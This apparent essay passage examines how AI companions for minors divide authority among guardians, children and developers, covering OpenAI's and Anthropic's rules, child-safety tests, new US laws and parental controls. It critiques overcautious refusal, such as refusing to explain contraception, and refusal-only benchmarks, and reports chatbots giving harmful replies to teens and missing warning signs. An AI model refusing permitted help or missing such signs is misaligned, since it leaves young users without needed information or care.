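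A direction puts something into the conversation, and the girl may not know where it came from. Some directions are harmless, such as when a mother tells the companion that her daughter is allergic to nuts, or asks it to give hints in chemistry instead of answers. Opinions are more difficult. When a father recommends his religion, his daughter knows whose opinion it is and can take that into account. If her companion recommends the same religion without mentioning him, she may think she has heard from two independent sources. This is much less objectionable if the companion tells her that her father believes this and asked it to bring the subject up. Falsehoods are worse, since neither a trust for her benefit nor a close relationship with her would ordinarily call for them.

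A father who uses the companion to find out whether his daughter has a boyfriend, or to make her less fond of a friend he dislikes, usually relies on her not knowing. This exploits her trust in the companion and, if Brighouse and Swift are right, bypasses the relationship that gives him his authority. A father who asks her himself has to listen to the answer, and may find out that he was wrong about the friend. Someone acting as her trustee could justify secret observation only if the danger was serious and asking her openly would make it worse. Open observation is easier to defend because a girl who knows her mother reads her chats can choose what to type, though she loses a place to think aloud.

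This order does not hold when the stakes differ. A ban that cuts off a lonely boy's only company may do more damage than an instruction to remind him about his retainer. Age also matters. For a 6-year-old, a companion is close to a babysitter, and it is not unusual for a parent to direct most of what it says and read the conversations.

### Guardians who disagree

The presumption in favour of fit parents doesn't help when two fit parents disagree, as when a mother wants the companion off at ten and a father would allow eleven. *Family Values*, by Brighouse and Swift, offers little help either, because it is mainly about why there should be parents at all. In practice, the product's design may decide the dispute. ChatGPT lets only one guardian link to a teen's account, so whichever parent links first controls the settings.

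Applying the stricter parent's limit gives each parent a veto. After a bitter divorce, a father could block the companion every evening his daughter spends with her mother. It would be better to let the parent she is staying with set quiet hours, since that parent has to get her to bed, although somebody would have to tell the companion where she is. Directing the companion or observing her through it should normally need both guardians' agreement, because these powers require a stronger justification and an objection from another fit parent is some evidence that it is missing. The companion also shouldn't help either parent collect material against the other.

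Separation can split a parent's rights from the parent's duties. The philosopher David Archard rejects the idea that the two always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* gives his example of an estranged, abusive parent who still has to support a child but has no rights over her. Paying for the subscription therefore doesn't prove that a parent has authority over the account. An estranged parent may also keep some say in decisions while doing none of the daily care. According to the encyclopedia, Millum bases parental rights on the work of raising a child, which would favour the parent who does that work. A custody order may divide rights and duties differently, and a developer shouldn't replace the order with a philosophical theory.

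Foster carers often look after a child every day without full authority over the child. New York's foster care system, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Smith v. Organization of Foster Families* (1977), rested on the policy that parents may raise their own children unless this would endanger the children's best interests. According to Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, a foster parent lacks the full authority of a legal custodian, and a parent who places a child with the agency remains the legal guardian. A foster mother can reasonably set quiet hours for the companion, as a babysitter could, but she may have no right to decide what it tells a boy about religion, especially if he is going back to his parents soon.

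Some children in care have no parent to ask. *Parham* allowed the state agency to speak for such a child, while acknowledging that there may be no adult who knows them thoroughly and cares for them deeply. Knowledge and affection are the main reasons for deferring to parents, so a companion has less reason to defer to a caseworker who has met the child twice.

### Proving guardianship

An adult who falsely claims to be a guardian can do more harm when the guardian account has more powers. If a stranger sets quiet hours, the girl loses some time for studying chemistry. If her 25-year-old boyfriend poses as her guardian and can read her conversations, he can learn whom she has told about him and persuade her to tell nobody else. Developers should therefore ask for stronger proof of guardianship before granting greater powers. A confirmed email address may be enough for quiet hours, but not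 for anything that reveals what she has written.

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) already requires an online service to get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, expects companies to use a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. It accepts, for example, a payment card used in a transaction or a check of a government identity document. These methods are good evidence that an identifiable adult has agreed, but much weaker evidence that the adult is the child's parent, since a driving licence doesn't list the holder's children. They also can't show that the adult has custody, that the other parent agrees, or that the custody arrangement will be the same next year. The consent allows a company to collect a child's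 information, but it doesn't settle whether the adult may decide what a companion tells the child.

The girl in the four cases is 15, so COPPA's consent rule doesn't cover her. The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would extend parental consent to teenagers. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes the bill, points out that companies would need a way to verify that an adult is a teenager's parent. It expects some to ask for identity documents or face scans, which would mean collecting more data about families. Strict checks could also shut out a grandmother who has raised a child for years but has no court papers. Families can also ignore the rules. EFF cites studies finding that most children below the minimum age who have social media accounts set them up with a parent's consent.

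Even perfect proof of guardianship would establish only who the guardian is. In Case 4, the girl could be telling the truth about being hit even if the parent produced a birth certificate and a custody order. The companion would then need a harm threshold, a level of expected harm above which the parent's decisions no longer bind it.

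## The developer's rules and the laws behind them

Even a guardian who can fully document their legal authority can use only the controls the developer has built. OpenAI has published detailed rules for handling conflicting instructions, so ChatGPT is a good example of how a company ranks the parties.

### Where a guardian fits in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It includes the chain of command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level. The version of December 2025 has five levels, from highest to lowest:

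- Root rules are fixed, and nobody can override them. Most of them forbid something, such as helping with acts of violence.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person using the product.
- Guidelines are defaults, on style for example, that the context alone can change.

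OpenAI uses "developer" only for its business customers. In ChatGPT, OpenAI itself holds the top two levels of authority and sometimes acts at the third. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples of how conflicts are resolved. A safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted overrides the default against abuse, because that default ranks lower than the request.

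Guardians have no level of their own. A father with a linked account is neither the user in his daughter's conversation nor one of OpenAI's business customers, and only OpenAI can supply system rules. At most he is a third party whose likely wishes the model may consider when it interprets someone else's instructions.

The father's wishes can still reach the model, and their rank depends on how they get there. If he changes a setting and OpenAI passes it on in a system message, that instruction outranks anything his daughter types. If he picks up her phone and types "don't help her after ten", the model has no evidence that the message came from anyone but the user. A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so she can cancel his instruction as soon as he hands the phone back. If she pastes in a text from him as a quotation, it has no authority.

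In ChatGPT, a father's authority comes from OpenAI. It is strong, but it covers only what OpenAI has chosen to offer him. The model may also be unable to tell that a rule is his. A system message that rules out contraception as a topic needn't reveal whether the rule came from a parent, a state law or a company lawyer, so the companion in Case 2 might not know whom the girl should ask about it. A limit on hours may not reach the model at all, since a product can lock the account itself. The companion then can't take into account a chemistry exam the next morning. OpenAI could solve part of this problem by labelling a parent's settings as the parent's.

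A business that sells a children's companion built on OpenAI's models could put parents' wishes into its instructions, which outrank the child's. OpenAI gives these businesses broad latitude and trusts that overly restrictive ones will lose out in an open market. That is plausible when the user is also the customer, but a companion that lets parents block anything and read everything may sell very well when parents are the ones buying it. OpenAI has published teen safety policies to help outside developers build products for younger users, but these still don't give guardians a rank of their own.

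### The Under-18 Principles

For teens, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. In December 2025 it added the Under-18 Principles, which cover ages 13 to 17, to its Model Spec. These are hard rules, so a teenager can't waive them by claiming to be mature for their age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments.

OpenAI promises to put teen safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. According to The Verge Today, one such goal is "maximum intellectual freedom". This commitment gives a girl's safety priority over what she asks for, but safety is only part of her welfare. Case 1 isn't about safety, so the commitment doesn't settle it. In Case 2, it could lead an overcautious company to treat any talk about sex with a 15-year-old as unsafe and refuse to explain contraception.

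Another commitment is to promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources. In Case 3 the companion should therefore encourage the girl to talk to someone who can sit with her. Because the commitment refers to "trusted" resources without specifying parents, the person in Case 4 could be an aunt or a school nurse. If the danger is imminent, OpenAI wants the model to urge a teen to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

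OpenAI also promises to treat teens like teens, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. That promise alone gives a model little guidance. The same principles cover 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, despite their difference in maturity. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, encourages developers to be more protective with younger users.

Finally, OpenAI commits to being transparent by setting clear expectations. In one of the principles' worked examples, ChatGPT explains to a teenager why it can't role-play as a girlfriend, which is better than changing the subject. The same commitment ought to apply to confidentiality. Before a girl types something that could trigger an alert to her parents, she should know that they may receive one, since a warning afterwards is of no use to her.

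OpenAI lists several higher-risk subjects in which the model should take extra care, including self-harm, sexual role-play, disordered eating and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". A model could respond to a request for secrecy in at least three ways. It could help the teen hide the behaviour, for instance by suggesting how to explain a bandage to her mother. It could discuss the problem without telling anyone else. Or it could refuse to promise secrecy and encourage her to tell an adult. Under the principles, the model should not help teens conceal unsafe behaviour from caregivers, which rules out the first response. The principles don't require the model to report her, and whether anyone alerts her mother depends on the product rather than on what the model writes.

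Because the rule covers only "unsafe" behaviour, it protects some privacy. The girl in Case 2 asks the companion not to tell her parents that she may be attracted to girls, and nothing about that is unsafe. Her questions about contraception are harder to classify, because under OpenAI's wording the model must decide whether sex at 15 is unsafe behaviour or an ordinary reason to want information. In Case 4 the parent is the one behaving unsafely, so a model that treated the child's wish for secrecy as a warning sign and pressed her to tell her parents would be applying the rule to the wrong person.

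### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic, which makes Claude, requires users of its own consumer apps to be at least 18. The Verge Today reported that in December 2025 the company was working on a new way to identify and remove younger users. But businesses can build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards, so Anthropic still needs a view about how Claude should treat a child.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal, Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but Anthropic says the order isn't strict, and it relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers, but it shouldn't guess someone's age from weak evidence. The constitution doesn't give guardians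 a separate role either, unless an operator passes on their instructions.

One part of the constitution would help the girl in Case 2. Whatever an operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. The same limits would apply to a parent's settings if they arrived through an operator. The parent could block contraception as a topic, but the companion couldn't pretend there was nothing to know about it.

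The adults-only rule lets Anthropic avoid weighing parents against children in its own apps, but it doesn't keep every child out. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 is treated as an adult until the company notices. If it notices because she wrote about harming herself, she may lose the companion when she most wants someone to talk to. Anthropic could reduce that harm by giving her crisis contacts and a way to save her conversations before it closes the account. The rule is still sound, since a company that doesn't think its product is good enough for teens shouldn't offer it to them just because some will get in anyway.

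### Tests of models with minors

Published rules show what a developer intends, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models fall short of them. The models lag behind changes to the Model Spec, and no training can cover every situation. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement over time, with a small part of the gain due to judging old models by new rules. But OpenAI is evaluating its own models, and a few examples for each rule can't show how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

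Researchers outside the companies have tested models with children's questions. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) built *MinorBench* after studying how pupils used and misused a chatbot at a middle school. They wrote 299 prompts in six categories, including sexual content, self-harm and substance use. They gave these to six models under four sets of background instructions that differed in how much guidance they included on protecting children. The models varied widely in how often they refused.

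In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) divided 200 prompts between two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. They took many of the prompts from existing collections designed to provoke harmful answers. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other models, rated the replies from 0 to 5 by how well the model refused, and found serious failures.

Both tests treat refusal as the right answer, so a model that refused everything would score very well. Refusing is reasonable when the request is for drug recipes, but it would be a mistake in Case 2. A better test would include questions that a model should answer for a 15-year-old and penalize every unnecessary refusal.

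Campaign groups have run tests that are closer to real use. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for businesses and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The repeated prompts didn't come from teen accounts, so that percentage doesn't measure how ChatGPT treats teens. The study also predates the Under-18 Principles.

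Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teens, and published their findings in November 2025. The chatbots often did well when a tester mentioned suicide or self-harm plainly in a single message. They did worse in longer, more realistic conversations, where they missed warning signs that came up one at a time. This is the most relevant result for Case 3, because the girl mentions harming herself in passing while talking about a friend. The testers concluded that none of the four was safe for this purpose. That supports caution, but newer models have since replaced those tested.

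None of these outside tests includes a conflict between parent and child. The testers play a child or write a child's messages, and nobody plays the parent. The results can't show whether a model would follow a father's topic block, tell his daughter that it exists, or stop deferring to him after she says he hits her. Researchers could test this fairly easily by keeping the girl's messages the same, changing only the parent's setting or the reason he gives for it, and comparing the replies.

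### What the law decides for everyone

Lawmakers can take some choices away from the minor, the guardian and the developer at once. In the US, states have done most of this. Both chambers of Congress considered laws on minors online in 2026 but enacted none, according to The National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*. Meanwhile state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August, as Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, noted. The most important measures for a child's companion are these:

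| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 5, 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Have a protocol for suicidal thoughts; tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep sexual content from them |
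| California, chatbot statute of 2026 | Signed in September 2026 | Assess risks to children, show efforts to remove them, and undergo an independent audit |
| New York, Article 48 | Signed on October 28, 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Withhold a list of "unsafe AI companion features" from minors |
| Federal GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee on April 30, 2026; not enacted | Bar minors from AI companions altogether |

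The two laws already in force interfere little with family decisions. EIN Presswire's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, a release from New York's governor, explains that Article 47 requires a companion to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Users can't turn this off and developers can't omit it, but few parents would want it removed. California's SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them, which gives families some leverage over a developer. California's newer statute, described in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, adds an outside auditor.

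Article 48 goes much further. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, so a general chatbot counts even if it isn't sold as a companion. According to the Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the system may not present itself to a minor as human or capable of human emotions, suggest that it has a personal relationship with her, offer opinions as its own, or flatter her. It may not encourage her to keep their conversations secret or to avoid getting help from suitable adults. It also may not use what she said about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in an earlier session.

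New York gives parents less say over AI chatbots than over social media. Under the state's law on addictive feeds, a parent can consent to a feed that the company would otherwise have to restrict, as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains. The exceptions to Article 48 cover customer service, research and technical help, and internal business use, but not parental consent. A company also can't require a family to waive its protections to use the product, because such contract terms are void.

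It is hard to see why any parent should be able to consent to sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. The limit on memory is more debatable. Suppose a 14-year-old tells her companion that she has diabetes and wants it to remember, and her mother agrees. A week later, the companion is still not allowed to use that information, even to warn her about a recipe. The restriction seems to apply only to information from the girl's own conversations, so her mother might be able to enter the diagnosis through a setting, but nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

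The memory limit would help some children as well. In Case 2 the companion couldn't connect the girl's questions about contraception with what she writes later that week about being attracted to girls, so it would infer less about her and have less to reveal by accident. In Case 3 it couldn't encourage her to hide their conversation from her mother, though the ban on encouraging secrecy wouldn't stop it from merely staying quiet. But the limits on memory and on questions about feelings could hamper a companion when a child discloses abuse.

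New York's law doesn't define flattery, and the girl in Case 1 wants to hear that she'll manage. Many replies fall between pointing to the six problems she has just solved, which gives her evidence, and calling her brilliant, which probably breaks the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Tech:NYC, an industry group, also complained of vague wording, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Because each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, a cautious developer may remove harmless warmth as well as manipulative warmth.

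The restrictions also depend on knowing who is a minor. A company must use a reasonable method to check age and can't just accept a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that the restrictions apply until the company confirms that a user is an adult. But the law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, so The Legal 500 suggests that a company may escape liability if a child gets past a proper check.

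Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from chatbots that simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. If the girl's chatbot fell under that definition, her father couldn't let her use it even with every control turned on. But the definition depends on what the product is designed to do, and the four cases arise from how she uses it. If the chatbot fell outside the definition because the company designed it as a general assistant, she could go on confiding in it.

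Reports differ on what remains in the bill. According to Newsmax, the committee limited age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes House and Senate versions that still contain the reminder and require an account for every chatbot. This broader version would make all adult users prove their age too.

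Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes blanket bans and age verification, and favours parental controls with safeguards against documented harms. The CHATBOT Act, a rival Senate bill, also relies on parental controls. Controls help only if parents use them, so children whose parents don't would have to rely mostly on Ambrose's safeguards.

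In August another Senate committee advanced four online child safety proposals that conflicted with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. The state laws aren't secure either. Courts are hearing challenges to many state laws on minors online, according to the National Law Review, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

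### The developer as an interested party

Except where the law sets limits, the developer decides what parents and children can do with the companion, and it has a financial interest in those decisions. When Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed Article 48, she told technology companies, "We will not allow you to monetize our children's mental health." A company's decision about whether late-night comfort counts as support for teens, for example, affects its revenue.

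OpenAI states in the Model Spec that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial" time on the site. The promise is useful because critics can hold the company to it, but outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI trained a model. OpenAI also decides what counts as "non-beneficial". An hour of conversation could comfort a user or keep them from sleeping, and the company will usually know only how long the conversation lasted.

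The developer also has an interest in limiting its legal liability. One of the three goals OpenAI lists for its models in the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. That risk has grown. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, agreed in January to settle her suit against Character Technologies and Google. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) also describes a suit by the family of Adam Raine, who died at 16. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

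Lawsuits like these can push a developer to protect children better, but they can also lead to rules that protect the company and harm the child. A developer that fears a parent's complaint may refuse to explain contraception, although the girl in Case 2 needs the explanation. One that fears another wrongful-death suit may alert parents at the slightest sign of distress, including a parent who would respond with violence. So even a rule that reduces use of the companion may be there to lower the developer's legal risk, and may leave the child worse off.

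The reply to all this is that somebody has to set minimum protections for every family, and only the developer can. Many parents will never link an account. Some don't know that their child uses a chatbot, and in Case 4 the linked parent may be the source of the danger. The girl can't protect herself from a fault in a product she can't inspect. The developer can change how the companion treats millions of children at once, including those with nobody looking after their interests.

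The reply is right that developers have to carry out the protections. Even New York needs OpenAI's engineers to turn "flattery" into something a model can avoid, and a new law may take years to catch up with a new product. But legislatures can also set minimum protections, and they don't earn more when a child stays up late using the product. The argument supports only minimum protections. It gives a developer good reason to refuse to help any child hide serious self-harm, whatever she or her parent wants, but no special authority over whether a girl may revise chemistry at twenty to eleven, since her family can decide that without the developer.

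A conflict of interest doesn't make every decision wrong either. Surgeons earn more when they operate, but patients still need them to say who needs surgery. Hospital records and second opinions provide a check on their decisions. A developer could accept similar checks by publishing its rules for minors, letting outsiders test them with teen accounts, and reporting how often it alerts parents by mistake. California's audit requirement is a step in that direction, though auditors will need to look for needless refusals and false alarms as well as dangerous answers.

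## How parental controls and teen modes divide control

Parental controls give the guardian and the minor each some power over a companion, and the developer keeps the rest. A teen mode is a set of restrictions and behaviours that a developer applies to users it believes are under 18. It leaves more decisions with the developer because it applies whether or not a guardian takes part.

ChatGPT's controls affect the most teens. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* describes a Pew survey in which 59% of teens had used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI and 9% for Character.AI.

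### ChatGPT since September 2025

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teen could invite the other to link accounts, and supervision began when the other accepted. The parent could then set quiet hours, turn off voice mode, memory and image generation, and keep the teen's conversations out of model training. Linking also switched on extra filters for graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent could switch these filters off.

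At first, a teenager got the extra filters only if a parent had heard of the controls and the teenager had agreed to link accounts. OpenAI later took over most of that decision. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages and applying the filters to anyone it thought was under 18. On August 18 it launched ChatGPT for Teens for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the aim was to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, 2026).

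Guardians gained some powers over the same period. In July 2026, OpenAI let them make new chats start in study mode, where ChatGPT gives hints and questions instead of answers, and expanded the alerts they could receive. *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of OpenAI's launch post, includes both changes in an update. In August, OpenAI added study hours, a schedule for study mode that either the teen or the parent can set.

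OpenAI announced some of these features before they were ready. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment from October 2026, found that the eating-disorder alerts announced in August did not start until September 10. OpenAI had not told parents when each feature would begin, so for more than three weeks parents could have believed they would get alerts that the company wasn't yet sending.

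### What the guardian and the teen can change

OpenAI's current rules, in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, keep the basic arrangement of 2025. Either the guardian or the teen can send the invitation to link accounts, and either can unlink them at any time. If the teen unlinks, the guardian receives a notice. A guardian can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one guardian.

Settings added since 2025 let the guardian turn off Health, a feature that connects ChatGPT to a teen's health data, and stop ChatGPT Work from visiting websites or running code that goes online. The teen can see which settings are on and ask ChatGPT about them, but can't change the ones her guardian manages.

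Linking accounts changes less than a parent might expect. Most features start on, but quiet hours and study mode start off. A father who links his account and leaves the settings alone may receive safety notifications, but his daughter can still use ChatGPT all night. The defaults also let OpenAI train its models on her conversations until she or her father opts out. Off would be the better default for training, since the company benefits from the data and the girl gets little from supplying it.

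None of the settings blocks a particular topic, so the father in Case 2 could not use them to make ChatGPT refuse questions about contraception. Turning off Health disconnects his daughter's data, but she can still ask health questions. Study mode comes closest to an instruction about what ChatGPT says, but it concerns only how ChatGPT teaches. The controls also don't let him read her conversations. OpenAI has given guardians wide power to restrict the companion but very little power to direct it or to observe the child through it, which roughly matches how easy each power is to justify.

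A guardian may be able to turn off "Reduce sensitive content", the setting that controls the extra filters, but a teen can't. A mother might turn it off for a 17-year-old who is studying a war and keeps running into the filter on graphic violence. He still wouldn't have an adult account, because neither he nor his mother can remove the other teen protections. If his mother leaves the setting on, he keeps the extra filters, even if a younger friend's mother has turned them off for her.

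In Case 1, quiet hours lock the girl out of ChatGPT, so she can't use it to request another half-hour. A parent can change some settings by asking ChatGPT and approving the change, but has to change quiet hours on the settings page. The girl would have to find her parent and ask. That is inconvenient at twenty to eleven, but it lets the parent who made the rule decide, and that parent may not have known about the exam.

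Common Sense Media notes that a teen with no linked guardian can set quiet hours for herself. This is useful for a girl who knows in the afternoon that she won't want to stop at ten. She can act on her calmer judgement without involving a parent, though she can also turn quiet hours off when they begin.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

If teen mode relied only on the stated birth date, children could avoid it by entering a false one. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated. The model may also use the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Its estimate can override a stated birth date and can change as the system collects more evidence. OpenAI says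 it applies the teen protections when the system isn't confident.

OpenAI's age-prediction system may mistakenly put an adult into teen mode. The account stays open, and the person receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, checks their age using a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only the person's date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults still object to handing over more personal data because a chatbot misjudged their age.

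The system may also mistake a minor for an adult. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this happened with roughly 12% of minors, when ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate held across all of them, about 12 million children and teens would be misclassified. OpenAI could catch more of them by accepting weaker evidence that a user is a minor, but this would also put more adults in teen mode. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly ChatGPT users, so around 900 million are adults, and each additional 1% of adults misclassified would give about 9 million people a reason to show Persona their faces. The company can reduce both errors only by improving the model or by checking everyone's age.

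Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would move an account into teen mode when the user appeared to be a young adolescent. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing as young adolescents about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. In some prompts they said they were 13. No account switched to teen mode, although ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13. A week may be too short, since the system considers how long an account has existed. But a direct statement of age is about the clearest evidence a user can give, and a parent who saw those replies might wrongly conclude that the protections were on.

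A mistake about a linked teen's age can also end supervision. When ChatGPT classifies an account as belonging to someone over 18, it removes the parental controls and teen protections and notifies both the parent and the teen. If it has misjudged a 15-year-old, her mother can't correct the error, because OpenAI allows only the teen to verify her age. Even after the girl does so, her mother may have to link the accounts again. OpenAI has a reason for this rule, since it shouldn't let one person submit another's face or passport, but a girl who prefers the adult version can keep it by doing nothing. The company could leave the controls on while a linked guardian disputes the change, and ask the account holder for proof of age before removing them.

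The protection has also varied by region. In January, OpenAI said that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks". Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI still gave that timeline on its help page on August 18.

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI first gave parents a tool that kept them informed, and later reserved the main decision for itself. The background was a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company's chatbot had drawn him into a harmful attachment and that the company had failed to protect children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued, and Garcia's case ended in the January 2026 settlement.

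While the suit was under way, the company introduced parental insights, which worked only if the teen added a parent's email address. Parents can see reports on their child's activity and time spent, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A mother could learn from a report that her son was spending hours a day with one character, but the report gave her no way to limit it.

Character.AI then barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters from November 25, 2025, though they can still make videos, stories and streams. A 17-year-old can't get an exemption through a parent's consent or by showing good judgement. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

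Character.AI may have given up less than it seems by banning minors from its chatbots. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that, according to chief executive Karandeep Anand, earlier protections, including filtered characters and limits on romantic conversation, had already driven away much of the company's under-18 user base. He expected more teens to leave after the ban. His account suggests that many teens will abandon a product that restricts them, and some have probably taken the same conversations to a general chatbot.

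The ban also depends on age checks. Anand said the company would use facial recognition and identity documents if its other methods failed. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, described a service where users entered their own birth dates, which they could easily falsify.

### Meta and Google

According to Fortune (2025), Meta planned in October 2025 to let parents block individual AI characters, the chatbot personalities on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app, or all of them, and read summaries of the topics their teens discussed with AI. Blocking one character is a more precise restriction than any ChatGPT offers. Parents would also learn more from the summaries than from OpenAI's controls. The girl in Case 2 might well prefer a parent who can restrict her companion but can't learn what she asked it.

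In January 2026, before the plan took effect, Meta said it would suspend teens' access to the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teens on Facebook and Instagram, including protections that involve AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

Google gives guardians of young children much firmer control. Parents use Family Link, its supervision system, to set up a Google account for a child under 13, and the child can't end the supervision. When Google began offering Gemini to these children in 2025, it told parents that they could switch it off and would be notified when the child first used it. Children could originally end supervision themselves at 13. Critics objected to emails in which Google told children about this, and in January 2026 the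 company said that it would require a parent's approval before they could do so.

| Product | Who can start or end supervision | What the guardian sets | What the guardian sees | What the child sees | What neither can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, late 2026 | Either can invite and the other must accept; either can unlink | Quiet hours, study mode, memory, voice, images, other features, model training, one content safeguard | The settings, and safety notifications without transcripts | The settings on her account | Teen mode's other protections |
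| Character.AI, since November 2025 | The teen starts it by adding a parent's email address | Nothing | Reports on activity and time spent | That a parent can receive reports | The ban on open-ended chat under 18 |
| Meta's AI characters, as planned in October 2025 | Depends on each app's supervision rules | Blocks on all characters or particular ones | Summaries of topics | Unclear | The suspension of teen access announced in January 2026 |
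| Gemini for under-13s, through Family Link | The parent starts it; the child can't end it | Whether the child can use Gemini | A notice of first use | That a parent supervises the account | Google's own safeguards for children |

Age explains some of the differences in the table. A 17-year-old with ChatGPT has a much better claim to end a parent's supervision than a 7-year-old with Gemini. But age doesn't explain why OpenAI lets a 15-year-old hold open-ended conversations under certain protections while Character.AI forbids them. Character.AI built its business on characters that people talk to for company, and lawsuits had made those conversations a serious risk to it, whereas OpenAI also offers help with homework.

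### How many families use the controls

Controls that a guardian must set up help only the families that do so. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls*, from the Spark & Stitch Institute, cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey which found that almost half of parents weren't using existing parental controls across various digital media. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They write for Common Sense Media's institute, which campaigns for stronger protections, but the survey gives their claim some support.

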